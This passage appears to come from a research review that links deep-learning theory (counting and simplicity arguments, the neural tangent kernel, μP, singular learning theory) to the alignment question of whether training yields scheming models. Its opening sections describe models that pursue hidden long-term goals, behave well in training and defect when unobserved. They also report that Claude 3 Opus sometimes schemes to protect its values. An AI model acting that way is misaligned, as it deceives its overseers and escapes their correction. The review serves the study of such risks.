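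Perfecting the proxies is slow because each refinement raises reward less than the last, and the model will probably learn that it is in training before that process finishes. Replacing them with a pointer to the developers' wishes is also slow, because even a slightly wrong pointer lowers reward. But if training merely turns a proxy into a long-term goal, the model gains a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards, and its reward rises sharply. After that, its reward no longer depends on what the goal is, so training does not correct the goal.

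With low path dependence, similar training runs all end at roughly the same solution, the simplest one by some standard. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this case, citing the work of Mingard and colleagues and experiments in which networks suddenly learn an exact rule after a long period of poor performance. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so Hubinger compared only the length of their goals. Writing a complicated human goal into the weights takes many bits, whereas a deceptive model can have a goal as short as "gold coins" and work out what the developers want each time it runs.

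That extra reasoning takes time, so a bias towards fast computation would disfavour deception. Hubinger doubted this bias would be strong enough, partly because in the double descent experiments the smallest models that could fit the data generalized worst. He did not claim to know the size of the overall bias. If it favours deception by 10 bits, a modest change to training might overcome it, but a bias of 10,000 bits might require a fundamental redesign.

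A reader of the talk objected to the step about goal length. To behave well in training, the deceptive model must already have, as part of its knowledge of the world, a full description of what training rewards and some way of referring to it. An honest model could use the same reference as its goal, so the deceptive model's goal would be shorter only by the difference in length between that reference and "gold coins", however complicated the developers' wishes are. Hubinger replies that a reference that works in every situation is itself complicated, and nobody has measured how complicated.

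### Counting goals and counting bits

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined these arguments in a 2023 report on scheming. According to the strict counting argument, which he explains without endorsing, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training should produce one, other things being equal. In the hazy version, which Carlsmith prefers, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

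*Simplicity arguments for scheming* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument that training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by how many of the network's parameters a program uses, which avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language. He warns against using "simple" to mean merely "more probable beforehand", because that would make the argument circular.

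A made-up example shows how sensitive such arguments are to small differences in program length. Suppose training produces each program with probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. If a schemer's goal is 10 bits shorter than an honest model's and the two programs are otherwise equally long, the schemer is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Now suppose the schemer also needs 15 bits of code to judge when to deceive. Its program is then 5 bits longer than the honest model's, and the honest model is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely.

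Small changes reverse the result again. If 13 of those 15 bits encode general planning ability that the honest model also needs, scheming takes only 2 extra bits, and the odds are 256 to 1 in its favour. If all 15 bits are extra but 1,024 equally short goals would each lead to scheming, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of getting one of them. Carlsmith thinks the additional thinking that scheming requires probably matters more than the simpler goals it allows. That is a judgement about how the 15 bits compare with the 10, and nobody has estimated either number for a real network.

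Carlsmith does refer to the theory, noting that if SGD behaves as Mingard and colleagues found, and random weights favour simple functions, simplicity would matter even before training starts to select for reward. He adds, "I haven't investigated this in any depth."

### The same argument applied to overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, February 2024) attacks the strict counting argument by constructing a parallel one. In the parallel argument, networks that generalize have to give fairly specific answers on new inputs, while networks that overfit can give any answers, so more networks overfit than generalize and training should produce one that overfits. Trained networks usually generalize, so Belrose and Pope argue that something must be wrong with this form of argument.

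Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000 to 9999) and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power 430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Requiring correct answers to the 992 training problems reduces the exponent only to about 430,096,561. The real network generalized, but a function chosen at random from those that remain would get each new problem right with probability 1/19,999. The share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute.

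Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, citing an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained normally scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to the good one in weight space.

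Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. They also think a network is unlikely to have a separate slot for its goal that could hold one goal as easily as another. In their view, talk of an AI's goals summarizes patterns in its behaviour, so one should predict the behaviour rather than count the goals.

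They went further and claimed that known inductive biases point against scheming. They described deep networks as collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to build. They also argued that spectral bias works against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1%.

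Neither of these biases supports so low a figure. Models can get around the limit on depth by writing out their reasoning. Spectral bias favours gradual functions, but a small change in the text can still easily produce a large change in behaviour. A language model already reverses its answer when the word "not" is added to a question. How gradual a function is depends on how its inputs are represented, and a model that has learned to recognize tests may represent tested and untested situations very differently.

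### Functions, programs and weights

Hubinger replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He gave the example of data points arranged in a line. Counting one way to learn the line and countless ways to memorize the points wrongly favours memorization, because countless programs also compute the line. If every program has 100 bits of space and the line takes up 50, the other 50 bits can have any values, which gives 2⁵⁰ versions. A memorizing program that needs 60 bits has only 2⁴⁰ versions. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions and predicts generalization, and Hubinger held that the same kind of count still favours deception.

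The two-weight model above shows that Hubinger was right about overfitting, since constant functions are a minority of the labellings but take up half of the weight space. Valle Pérez and colleagues had documented this effect on a much larger scale six years earlier, and it is probably the best explanation of why the overfitting argument fails. According to one commenter, a draft of the essay had made the same point, that both counting arguments are flawed because they count functions instead of settings of the weights. Hubinger said he would have been much happier with that version.

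Belrose answered that the most natural reading of the argument was as a count of functions, grouped by the goals they express, because Hubinger's talk had said that there is essentially only one model with exactly the developers' goal, which makes little sense as a count of weight settings. Hubinger replied that the text was a transcript of a high-level talk. Belrose also objected that training adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure rather than searching over programs of varying length, so results about idealized programs may not carry over. This objection reflected a deeper disagreement about whether there is any fact of the matter about which algorithm a network implements.

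Belrose and Hubinger came close to agreeing on a method. Belrose pointed out that a Gaussian process of the kind Mingard and colleagues used already gives a realistic prior for neural networks. Hubinger wrote that this was "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like", but that such low-level mathematics is hard to connect to a high-level property like deception. Belrose challenged him to make the argument in that form, but nobody in the exchange did.

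### Reasoning without knowing the bias

Carlsmith defended the hazy argument with an example. Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he recently played golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly about his leisure, but that is little evidence about where he ate.

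The fact that SGD avoids overfitting is similarly weak evidence about scheming unless someone can name a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. Carlsmith said the obvious candidate is simplicity, which brings back the simplicity argument. He also said the essay omitted two of his report's arguments about the path training takes. In one, a model develops an ambitious goal before it understands its training and begins to scheme once it does. In the other, training moves the model to the top-scoring goal nearest the one it already has.

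Belrose and Pope replied that the hazy version of the counting argument still relies on spreading probability roughly evenly over outcomes, and that a process with more steps gives less reason to do so. This is a fair criticism of any precise estimate, but it doesn't justify confidence in the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith's challenge to name the property remains harder to answer than this criticism.

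In a later exchange under the essay, one reviewer returned to CoinRun, noting that Langosco and colleagues had largely fixed their agent by moving the coin in 2% of levels. Astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those levels, yet the agent learned to seek the coin, presumably because the alternatives were more complicated. Steven Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity are two aspects of the same thing, since a shorter specification leaves more bits free to vary. He also argued that the comparison with CoinRun fails for a capable schemer, which would act as if it had the intended goal on those levels too.

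Byrnes conceded that counting provides negligible evidence if other reasons already rule out scheming as a realistic possibility for a model that understands its situation. His argument takes powerful planning ability as given. In the made-up example, this means assuming that most of the 15 bits are already accounted for. The reviewer, who had grudgingly scored the essay's core point at +9, lowered the score to +1.

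### What the experiments could detect

The experiment by Mingard and colleagues could not have distinguished a schemer from an honest model. It treats two networks as the same function if they label the test images identically, and a schemer and an honest model would give the same labels on any test that resembles training. Hubinger's talk obscures this limitation by describing the experiment as a comparison of final weights. To tell the two apart, a study would need a network capable of scheming and inputs on which a schemer would defect.

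The starting point also differs. Both Oxford papers concern networks that begin with random weights. Hubinger wrote in the 2024 exchange that he worries most about deceptive alignment arising after pretraining, when a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text. Its weights are then far from random, and a simplicity bias among random networks does not necessarily hold among small changes to a trained one.

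The measures of simplicity don't match either, and when writers on scheming speak of bits, they are mostly borrowing the term. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how compressible a list of outputs is. The case for scheming depends on how many weights it takes to represent a goal, given everything else the network has learned. Kolmogorov complexity covers both in principle, but it is uncomputable, and no experiment has shown that its practical substitutes are informative about goals.

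The theory does settle how to count functions. Each function should be weighted by the share of possible weight settings that produce it, not counted equally. This rules out the crudest form of the strict counting argument and also explains why Belrose and Pope's parallel does not refute every other form. The work of Mingard and colleagues was among Hubinger's main reasons for taking low path dependence seriously, but he relied on it only lightly, since he reached the same conclusion under high path dependence. Carlsmith only cited it.

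### Newer accounts of AI motivations

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, restate the debate for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. They predict a motivation's influence from how well the behaviour it causes gets it selected, and from an "implicit prior" that covers everything else. Several motivations do equally well on selection, including seeking reward for its own sake, scheming, and a patchwork of narrow habits that together earn high reward. Which of these prevails then depends on the prior, so the older arguments reappear as arguments about the prior.

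Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming over a patchwork of habits, because one general motive can replace many special rules. The counting argument favours scheming over reward-seeking, because many long-term goals lead to scheming. Speed favours reward-seeking over scheming, because a reward-seeker can skip the reasoning about why reward serves some distant goal, and habits are faster still. Mallen and Shlegeris note that older discussions usually meant the simplicity of a goal in isolation, whereas they consider all the parameters that a motivation requires, which is closer to what the learning theorists measured. But they name Carlsmith as their source for these arguments and do not mention Mingard or Valle Pérez.

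They give more weight to what a model learned in pretraining, which they think still substantially shapes the behaviour of current models. They also note that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, sometimes schemes to protect values such as animal welfare, though it rarely schemes in general. Observed cases like this should count as stronger evidence against the 0.1% estimate than any prior over goals, even if researchers chose the situations that elicited the behaviour. When a reader suggested that more thought about the prior would be fruitful, Mallen answered that more research, particularly empirical research, would be welcome.

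Follow-up work has mostly developed the part about selection. A comment on *Physics of RL* (2026) credits it with formalizing why training on varied tasks might favour general motives such as reward-seeking, and with suggesting that some motives prevail because they improve faster. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) identifies the effect of a model's reflection on its motives as the most important omission.

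The dispute about counting has also continued without the theory. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. A "random chord" has no definite meaning until one specifies the sampling method, and the post argues that the same is true of a random AI goal.

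One reader proposed considering every possible setting of an enormous transformer's weights and asking what fraction of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The reader expected that fraction to be vanishingly small. The post's author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but argued that hardly any of the possible genomes for animals at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Valle Pérez and colleagues carried out the reader's procedure on small networks in 2018, but neither side mentions their work.

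## The neural tangent kernel and feature-learning limits

Sampling random weights shows which functions an untrained network is most likely to compute, but not how training turns one function into another. In 2018, theorists found how to calculate that change exactly in the limit of infinite width. The calculation interested alignment researchers because it gives an explicit inductive bias that they can in principle evaluate on any new input. Its drawback is that a network in this limit never learns new internal features.

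### From gradients to a kernel

A network's output f(x, θ) depends on the input x and the weights θ. For small changes in the weights, one can replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight changes. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x.

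Suppose the network trains on one example, with input x₁ and label y₁. If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient descent step with step size η changes the weights by −η(f(x₁) − y₁)g(x₁). Putting this into the approximation gives the change in the output for any input x:

change in f(x) = −η (f(x₁) − y₁) K(x, x₁), where K(x, x₁) = g(x) · g(x₁)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the function K in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the kernel is large, and correcting the network on one input strongly affects its output on the other. The effects of several training examples add up.

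In the earlier two-weight model, the gradient is the input. The kernel is therefore 5 between the training input (1, 2) and itself, and 1 between (1, 2) and the new input (1, 0). The first training step had a step size of 0.1 and an error of 5, so it raised the prediction by 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5 on the training input and by 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 on the new one.

If the kernel stays the same throughout training, one can add up all the steps. A network that starts with an output of zero everywhere ends at

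f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, K(X, X) is the table of values between all pairs of training inputs, and Y lists the labels. This is kernel regression, a method much older than the NTK. For the new input (1, 0), it gives 1 × 1/5 × 5 = 1, the answer that gradient descent reached from zero. A network with other starting outputs keeps them, and the formula is applied only to its errors. From the weights (4, −2), for example, the output on the new input starts at 4 and ends at 4 + 1 = 5, as before.

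In a real network, the gradients change as the weights change, so the kernel changes too. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a limit that stays constant during training. The formula for this limit depends on the network's depth, its activation function and the spread of its initial weights. In their experiment, the kernel of a network 500 neurons wide grew noticeably over 200 training steps, while that of a network 10,000 neurons wide hardly changed.

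### Fast and slow modes

The kernel also determines what a network learns first. Suppose two training inputs are similar, with a kernel value of 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between the two. If the network's output is too low by the same amount on both, correcting one also reduces the error on the other, and the error shrinks at a rate of 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If the output is too low on one and too high by the same amount on the other, the corrections nearly cancel, and the rate is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01.

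These two patterns of error are the eigenmodes of the kernel, and the rates are their eigenvalues. The error along a mode with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt), where t is training time. It halves after about 0.69 units of time when λ is 1 and about 69 units when λ is 0.01. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common 100 times as fast as the difference between them.

Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode is almost constant across the images, and the second takes about 42 times as long to learn. They suggest that this difference in speed explains why early stopping can help, because the modes learned more slowly are typically noisier. The difference also explains spectral bias whenever slowly varying patterns have the larger eigenvalues.

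### Why the features stay fixed

For example, a network with one hidden layer of n = 10,000 neurons might multiply each neuron's activation by an output weight of about 1, add up the results and divide by √n = 100. Because of this division, each neuron has a gradient of about 1/100, so a training step with a learning rate of 1 changes its activation by about 1/100. That change is also divided by 100, so it changes the output by only about 1/10,000. But training pushes all the neurons in directions that reduce the error, so the 10,000 contributions add up to a change of about 1 in the output.

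The output can therefore change a lot while each neuron barely changes. With a million neurons, each would move by only about 1/1,000. Jacot and colleagues noted this in their original paper and added that the small changes matter collectively, so the lower layers still contribute to learning. But a neuron that starts out responding to a random pattern will not come to detect an eye or a verb.

Mean-field scaling divides the total by n instead of √n and multiplies the learning rate by n to compensate. It is named after a method in physics that replaces many individual interactions with their average. The table compares rough sizes for 10,000 neurons after one training step.

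| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on each neuron's contribution | 1/√n = 0.01 | 1/n = 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | 1 | n = 10,000 |
| Change in each neuron's activation | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |

Under mean-field scaling, training changes each neuron's activation by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the network can learn features even at infinite width. The kernel changes during training, so the kernel regression formula no longer applies. The initial output also shrinks to zero as the network widens, because the neurons' random contributions partly cancel and their sum grows more slowly than the width it is divided by.

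Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, in the NTK limit, pretraining a network on one task is no better than random initialization when the network is given a new final layer and trained on a new task, even if that training adjusts every layer. They called this a fatal weakness of NTK theory as a model of practical networks. It is a particular problem for alignment because language models depend on pretraining.

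### Tensor Programs and μP

The mean-field limit was best understood for networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu placed both limits in a common family of scalings, in which the multiplier on each layer's weights, the initial size of those weights and the learning rate are each set as a power of the width. Some choices of exponents make the outputs explode, and others leave the network's function unchanged during training. For standard fully connected networks, Yang and Hu proved that every remaining choice leads either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem applies when training time does not grow with width.

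The Tensor Programs method represents training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple operations on each neuron. In a very wide network, the activations in a layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution. A general theorem shows how to compute each new distribution from the earlier ones, so researchers can follow the network through training without simulating every neuron.

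Yang and Hu tested the feature-learning limit on Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. The NTK limit scattered the names of US cities and states essentially at random, while the feature-learning limit separated cities from states. The feature-learning limit also outperformed the NTK limit on word analogies and on recognizing characters from a few examples. Finite-width networks approached its performance as they became wider.

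The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is the scaling that lets every layer learn as much as possible without exploding. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) put it to its main practical use, which is choosing hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers fix before training. As the width of a simple image network grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten with the usual scaling but stayed roughly constant with μP, apart from adjustments that the theory specifies. With the common optimizer Adam, for example, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to the width. If 0.004 works best at width 256, the rule gives 0.001 at width 1,024.

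Developers can therefore tune a small model and carry its settings over to a large one. A large model trained with settings from a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. Settings for dropout and weight decay, which discourage overfitting, do not transfer this way.

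*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP "a notable achievement of modern theory of deep learning". Researchers have since extended it to deeper networks and to models that use only some of their parts for each input, but the theory remains incomplete. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths appeared only in 2026, and it covers linear networks. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings change when training runs are longer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay.

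μP is a clear success for learning theory, and this line of work was a large part of why LawrenceC softened his judgement of the field in 2026. But μP controls how large the updates in each layer are, and does not predict which features those updates create. It makes powerful models cheaper to train without helping anyone predict their goals.

### Lottery tickets and the tangent space

Alignment researchers were discussing kernel theory before μP existed. interstice's *Recent Progress in the Theory of Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey on the Alignment Forum, explained the infinite-width results and reported that a kernel derived from a deep image network reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, six percentage points below the network itself. It said the theory was not yet directly useful for alignment, but that understanding networks' implicit bias could become crucial in the long run.

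In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth used the theory to reinterpret the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT had proposed it in 2018, as *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* recounts. They found that a large random network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can reach accuracy similar to the full network's in a similar number of steps when trained alone. In a stronger version that circulated on the forums, one subnetwork is already decent at the task before training, and training strengthens it while suppressing the rest.

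In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth doubted that randomly initialized networks already contain circuits for recognizing dogs. He suggested that the tickets are instead the functions in the network's parameter tangent space, which are those the straight-line approximation can produce. Training would then pick, more or less at random, one that fits the data. He relied on Mingard and colleagues for the claim that this picture explains most of the performance of large networks, but said he was not confident enough to bet against an expert.

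A network with two weights shows which functions the linear approximation can and can't produce. The network computes a·sin(bx), starting from a = 1 and b = 1. Its gradient with respect to the weights consists of sin x and x·cos x, so the approximation can add any linear combination of these two functions to the starting output. It can't produce sin 2x, although the real network can by changing b to 2. The functions available to combine are therefore fixed at the start unless training leaves the tangent space.

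One commenter objected that Frankle and Carbin had shown only that certain subnetworks train well in isolation, not that ordinary training finds them. The commenter also cited a follow-up study of larger networks, in which the subnetworks reached full accuracy only if their weights came from a point early in training rather than from the start. Another commenter cited an experiment that reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by removing connections from a random network without adjusting the remaining weights. Wentworth answered that removing connections changes what the other neurons compute, so it is a form of training.

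A third commenter proposed a direct test that would compare the best solution in a network's tangent space with the result of ordinary training. Wentworth thought existing results were basically equivalent to this test, though he was not sure.

### The dispute over features

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, another forum post from 2021, argued that the kernel picture could not be the whole explanation. It drew on Yang and Hu, and also criticized Gaussian process models, such as those Mingard and colleagues had used. In both limits, the neurons do not adapt to the task, so any useful feature, such as a car detector, would have to exist at initialization. The post concluded that the close match between random sampling and training might not extend beyond simple tasks.

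Wentworth objected in the comments that a change too small to see in single neurons might still be large in a combination of them, and that interpretability researchers often study such combinations. The post's author agreed that a few combinations change substantially, but argued that this gives only a very weak form of transfer. Knowing about eyes, for example, would help on a second task only if eyes were related to the right answer in the same way as in the first.

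Wentworth also found a study that seemed to show successful transfer with the NTK, but then noticed that the researchers had computed the kernel after training the network in the usual way to learn good representations.

The author then described an experiment much like the test proposed under Wentworth's post. Researchers had computed the kernels of finite networks and compared the kernel solutions with those from ordinary training. The kernel solution's accuracy was 0.5% lower on handwritten digits, 13% lower on CIFAR and 18% lower on a subset of ImageNet. Widening the networks closed part of the gap. Wentworth said this moved him "moderately" towards the view that these models do not learn features.

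This evidence weakens the tangent-space account of lottery tickets, because the gap was largest on the hardest task. It also limits what we can conclude from Mingard and colleagues' experiments, which used fairly easy data. Those experiments may describe small networks well but miss much of what a pretrained language model has learned.

The discussion also raised a problem for arguments about scheming that rely on simplicity. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used implies that functions with a high probability under random weights are simple, but not that every simple function has a high probability. A program for scheming could therefore be short even if training almost never finds it.

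### An explicit prior

In 2022, participants in a training programme for alignment researchers returned to the theory under Wentworth's supervision. Their post, *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, began with the ambiguous goal in CoinRun. They wanted a precise measure of the inductive bias that determines which goal a network learns in such cases. Program length was unsuitable because the parity function, which checks whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short program but is hard for networks to learn.

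Kernel regression offers such a measure because its answer is also the most probable one under a particular prior. For a list of labels y on a fixed set of inputs, the prior is

log probability of y = constant − ½ Σ (y · vᵢ)² / λᵢ

where each vᵢ is an eigenmode of length 1, λᵢ is its eigenvalue, and y · vᵢ measures how much of that mode the labels contain. A labelling is improbable if it relies heavily on modes with small eigenvalues.

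In the example with two similar inputs, the labels (1, 1) lie entirely in the mode with eigenvalue 1, so the last term is ½ × 2/1 = 1. The labels (1, −1) lie entirely in the mode with eigenvalue 0.01, so the term is ½ × 2/0.01 = 100. Under the prior, the first labelling is therefore e⁹⁹, or about 10⁴³, times as probable as the second. This is an exact version of the idea that networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs.

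The participants computed the modes for a small network whose inputs were evenly spaced points on a line segment. All but the first few modes were sine waves. They concluded that this meant "not too much" for alignment. They could not translate a question such as whether a network is deceptive into a statement about sine waves. They hoped that later work might prove, for instance, that a network is very unlikely to learn a limited kind of tree search. They also suggested using the kernel to check whether a network treats a lion in the snow as more similar to a lion in grass or to a husky in the snow.

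A commenter explained that the sine waves partly reflect the choice of data. If shifting all the inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, its modes must be waves, as in Fourier analysis, but more realistic data could produce different modes. The larger problem is that the prior assigns probabilities to outputs on chosen inputs, while deception also concerns the reasons behind those outputs. Yang and Hu noted that in the kernel limit, the next change in the outputs depends only on the current outputs and the training data, not on internal activations. A model of training that omits changes in internal representations is of little use for explaining how a network acquires a hidden goal.

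One of the post's authors disputed the importance of feature learning, arguing that a prior that correctly predicted how networks generalize would be a useful theory even if it did not describe their neurons. A critic replied that researchers can see neurons adapting to tasks, and that the benefits of pretraining depend on this adaptation. The author's argument is sound in principle, but it requires a prior that predicts correctly, and the NTK fell well short on CIFAR and ImageNet.

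It also failed in the author's later tests, where a three-layer network trained on five data points produced a curve with two odd bumps. For one bump, the prior favoured a far larger value than the network produced, and for the other it pointed in the wrong direction. The author wrote that these results were deeply confusing and might reflect a mistake in the theory or the code. The formula for the prior is exact in the infinite limit, but these tests did not confirm that it described even this small network.

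The distillation counts as having used the theory, by this report's grades of influence, because its whole method depended on the NTK. It was also a serious attempt to connect a theorem to goal misgeneralization, but it produced no prediction about CoinRun or any other case of misaligned goals.

### Features from the trained kernel

Kernel ideas later reappeared in alignment research in other forms. One is recursive feature machines, which add feature learning to kernel methods. Another is an explanation of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Jennifer Lin's October 2025 post, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, continues the forum discussion most directly. It links to the earlier posts and responds to their main objection.

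She computes the kernel after training instead of before it. This kernel, called the empirical NTK, reflects the features the network has learned, so the argument that the original kernel cannot change does not apply. Each eigenmode assigns a number to every input in a dataset. If a mode assigns high numbers to passages where the next word is a noun and low numbers to other passages, it may correspond to a feature the network uses.

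The original version of Lin (2025), *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested this on a toy model of superposition and on a small network that adds numbers modulo 29, keeping only the remainder after division by 29. The May 2026 revision reports three settings, the first of which is the addition network. Researchers already knew that such a network adds by representing numbers as waves, and that it shows grokking, a sudden jump in test accuracy long after it has fitted the training data.

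The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 modes and again after the next 56. The first group matched the waves for the two separate input numbers. The second group matched the waves for their sum and difference. For the sum, the overlap was 26.53 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.80 for random directions. This second match developed during training and grew fastest around when test accuracy began to jump.

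The first group is weaker evidence of feature learning because it was there before training. Lin traces it to how the network receives its inputs, which gives the kernel the same kind of shift symmetry that produced sine waves in the distillation. She suggests that one might have predicted from the kernel at initialization that the network would use waves. A kernel computed after training could not provide this kind of prediction about what training selects.

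The second setting was a one-layer transformer trained on the same problem. Such a transformer uses only a few wave frequencies, which depend on its random starting weights, and the run Lin analysed used two. She calculated a separate kernel for each part of the network. The leading modes matched the waves at those two frequencies, with overlaps between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4. In the final layer, however, the kernel reduces to a comparison of the network's activations on different inputs, so the match there does not show any advantage over studying the activations directly.

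In the third setting, Lin tested for such an advantage in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. She computed the top 25 modes in each of the model's 18 layers, using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories, and checked whether any mode picked out grammatical features of the next word. For comparison, she did the same with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. She chose the best direction for each feature on half the passages and scored it on the other half.

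The score is the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of 14 features. It scored 0.994 against PCA's 0.964 for nouns and 0.799 against 0.718 for plural words. The exception was the third person, where it scored 0.841 against 0.859. Most of the improvements are modest, and PCA is a basic comparison. Lin did not compare the kernel with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, because the dataset was probably too small to train one. She sees the kernel's ability to work with so little data as an advantage.

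Lin's work uses the NTK, a theoretical quantity, as a measuring tool. The theorem that made the NTK famous does not justify this method, because the networks she studied are outside the limit where the theorem holds. She describes her hypothesis as a conjecture motivated by theory, and does not yet know why it works as well as it does. The Long-Term Future Fund and PIBBSS, a research programme now called Principles of Intelligence, supported the work.

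Lin suggests that the kernel could eventually help researchers monitor when a model acquires particular features during training. The evidence from language models so far concerns grammar in one small model, which is far from a test for deception. It is also correlational, since Lin has not shown that intervening on the directions she found changes what the model does.

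## Singular learning theory as an alignment research programme

The NTK limit leaves out changes in a network's internal features. Singular learning theory avoids that restriction by studying how the loss varies around a solution, whatever features the solution uses. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than two decades as a theory of Bayesian learning, without any safety motive. Since 2023, a group of alignment researchers has built a research programme on it.

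### Why parameter counts mislead

Classical statistics penalizes a model for every parameter. This makes sense if different parameter settings give different predictions, because enough data will then identify one best setting. In a singular model, that assumption fails, usually because many settings compute the same function. Neural networks are singular. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output.

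A case with two weights, u and v, shows why this matters. If the loss is u² + v², the weights with a loss below a small number ε form a disc of area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. If instead only the sum of the weights affects the output, and the loss is (u + v)², the weights with a loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so the same change in ε makes its area only 10 times smaller.

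Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, is the exponent in this relationship. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum ≈ constant × ε^λ

The disc has λ = 1 and the strip has λ = ½. In general, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, and a flat direction adds nothing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states that λ equals half the number of parameters in a regular model and is often smaller in a singular one. A solution with a low λ works without many precisely set weights. This measure of simplicity differs from the description lengths in the scheming debate.

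### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning starts with a prior over the weights and multiplies the prior probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of data points and L is the average loss on them. After rescaling, the result is the posterior. To compare two regions of weight space, one adds up these products within each region and takes minus the logarithm, which gives the region's free energy. The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. Watanabe proved that the leading terms are

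free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss of the best solution in the region. The second term comes from the volume of good weights. With n data points, settings whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The remaining settings have a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.008 and λ = 100.

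| Data points | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Higher posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 + 576 = 1,576 | 800 + 1,151 = 1,951 | A |
| 317,000 | 3,170 + 633 = 3,803 | 2,536 + 1,267 = 3,803 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 + 691 = 10,691 | 8,000 + 1,382 = 9,382 | B |

The accuracy and complexity terms are equal when 0.002n = 50 log n, which happens at roughly 317,000 data points. The posterior favours the simpler, less accurate solution below that number and the more accurate one above it, because the accuracy term grows in proportion to n while the complexity term grows only with log n.

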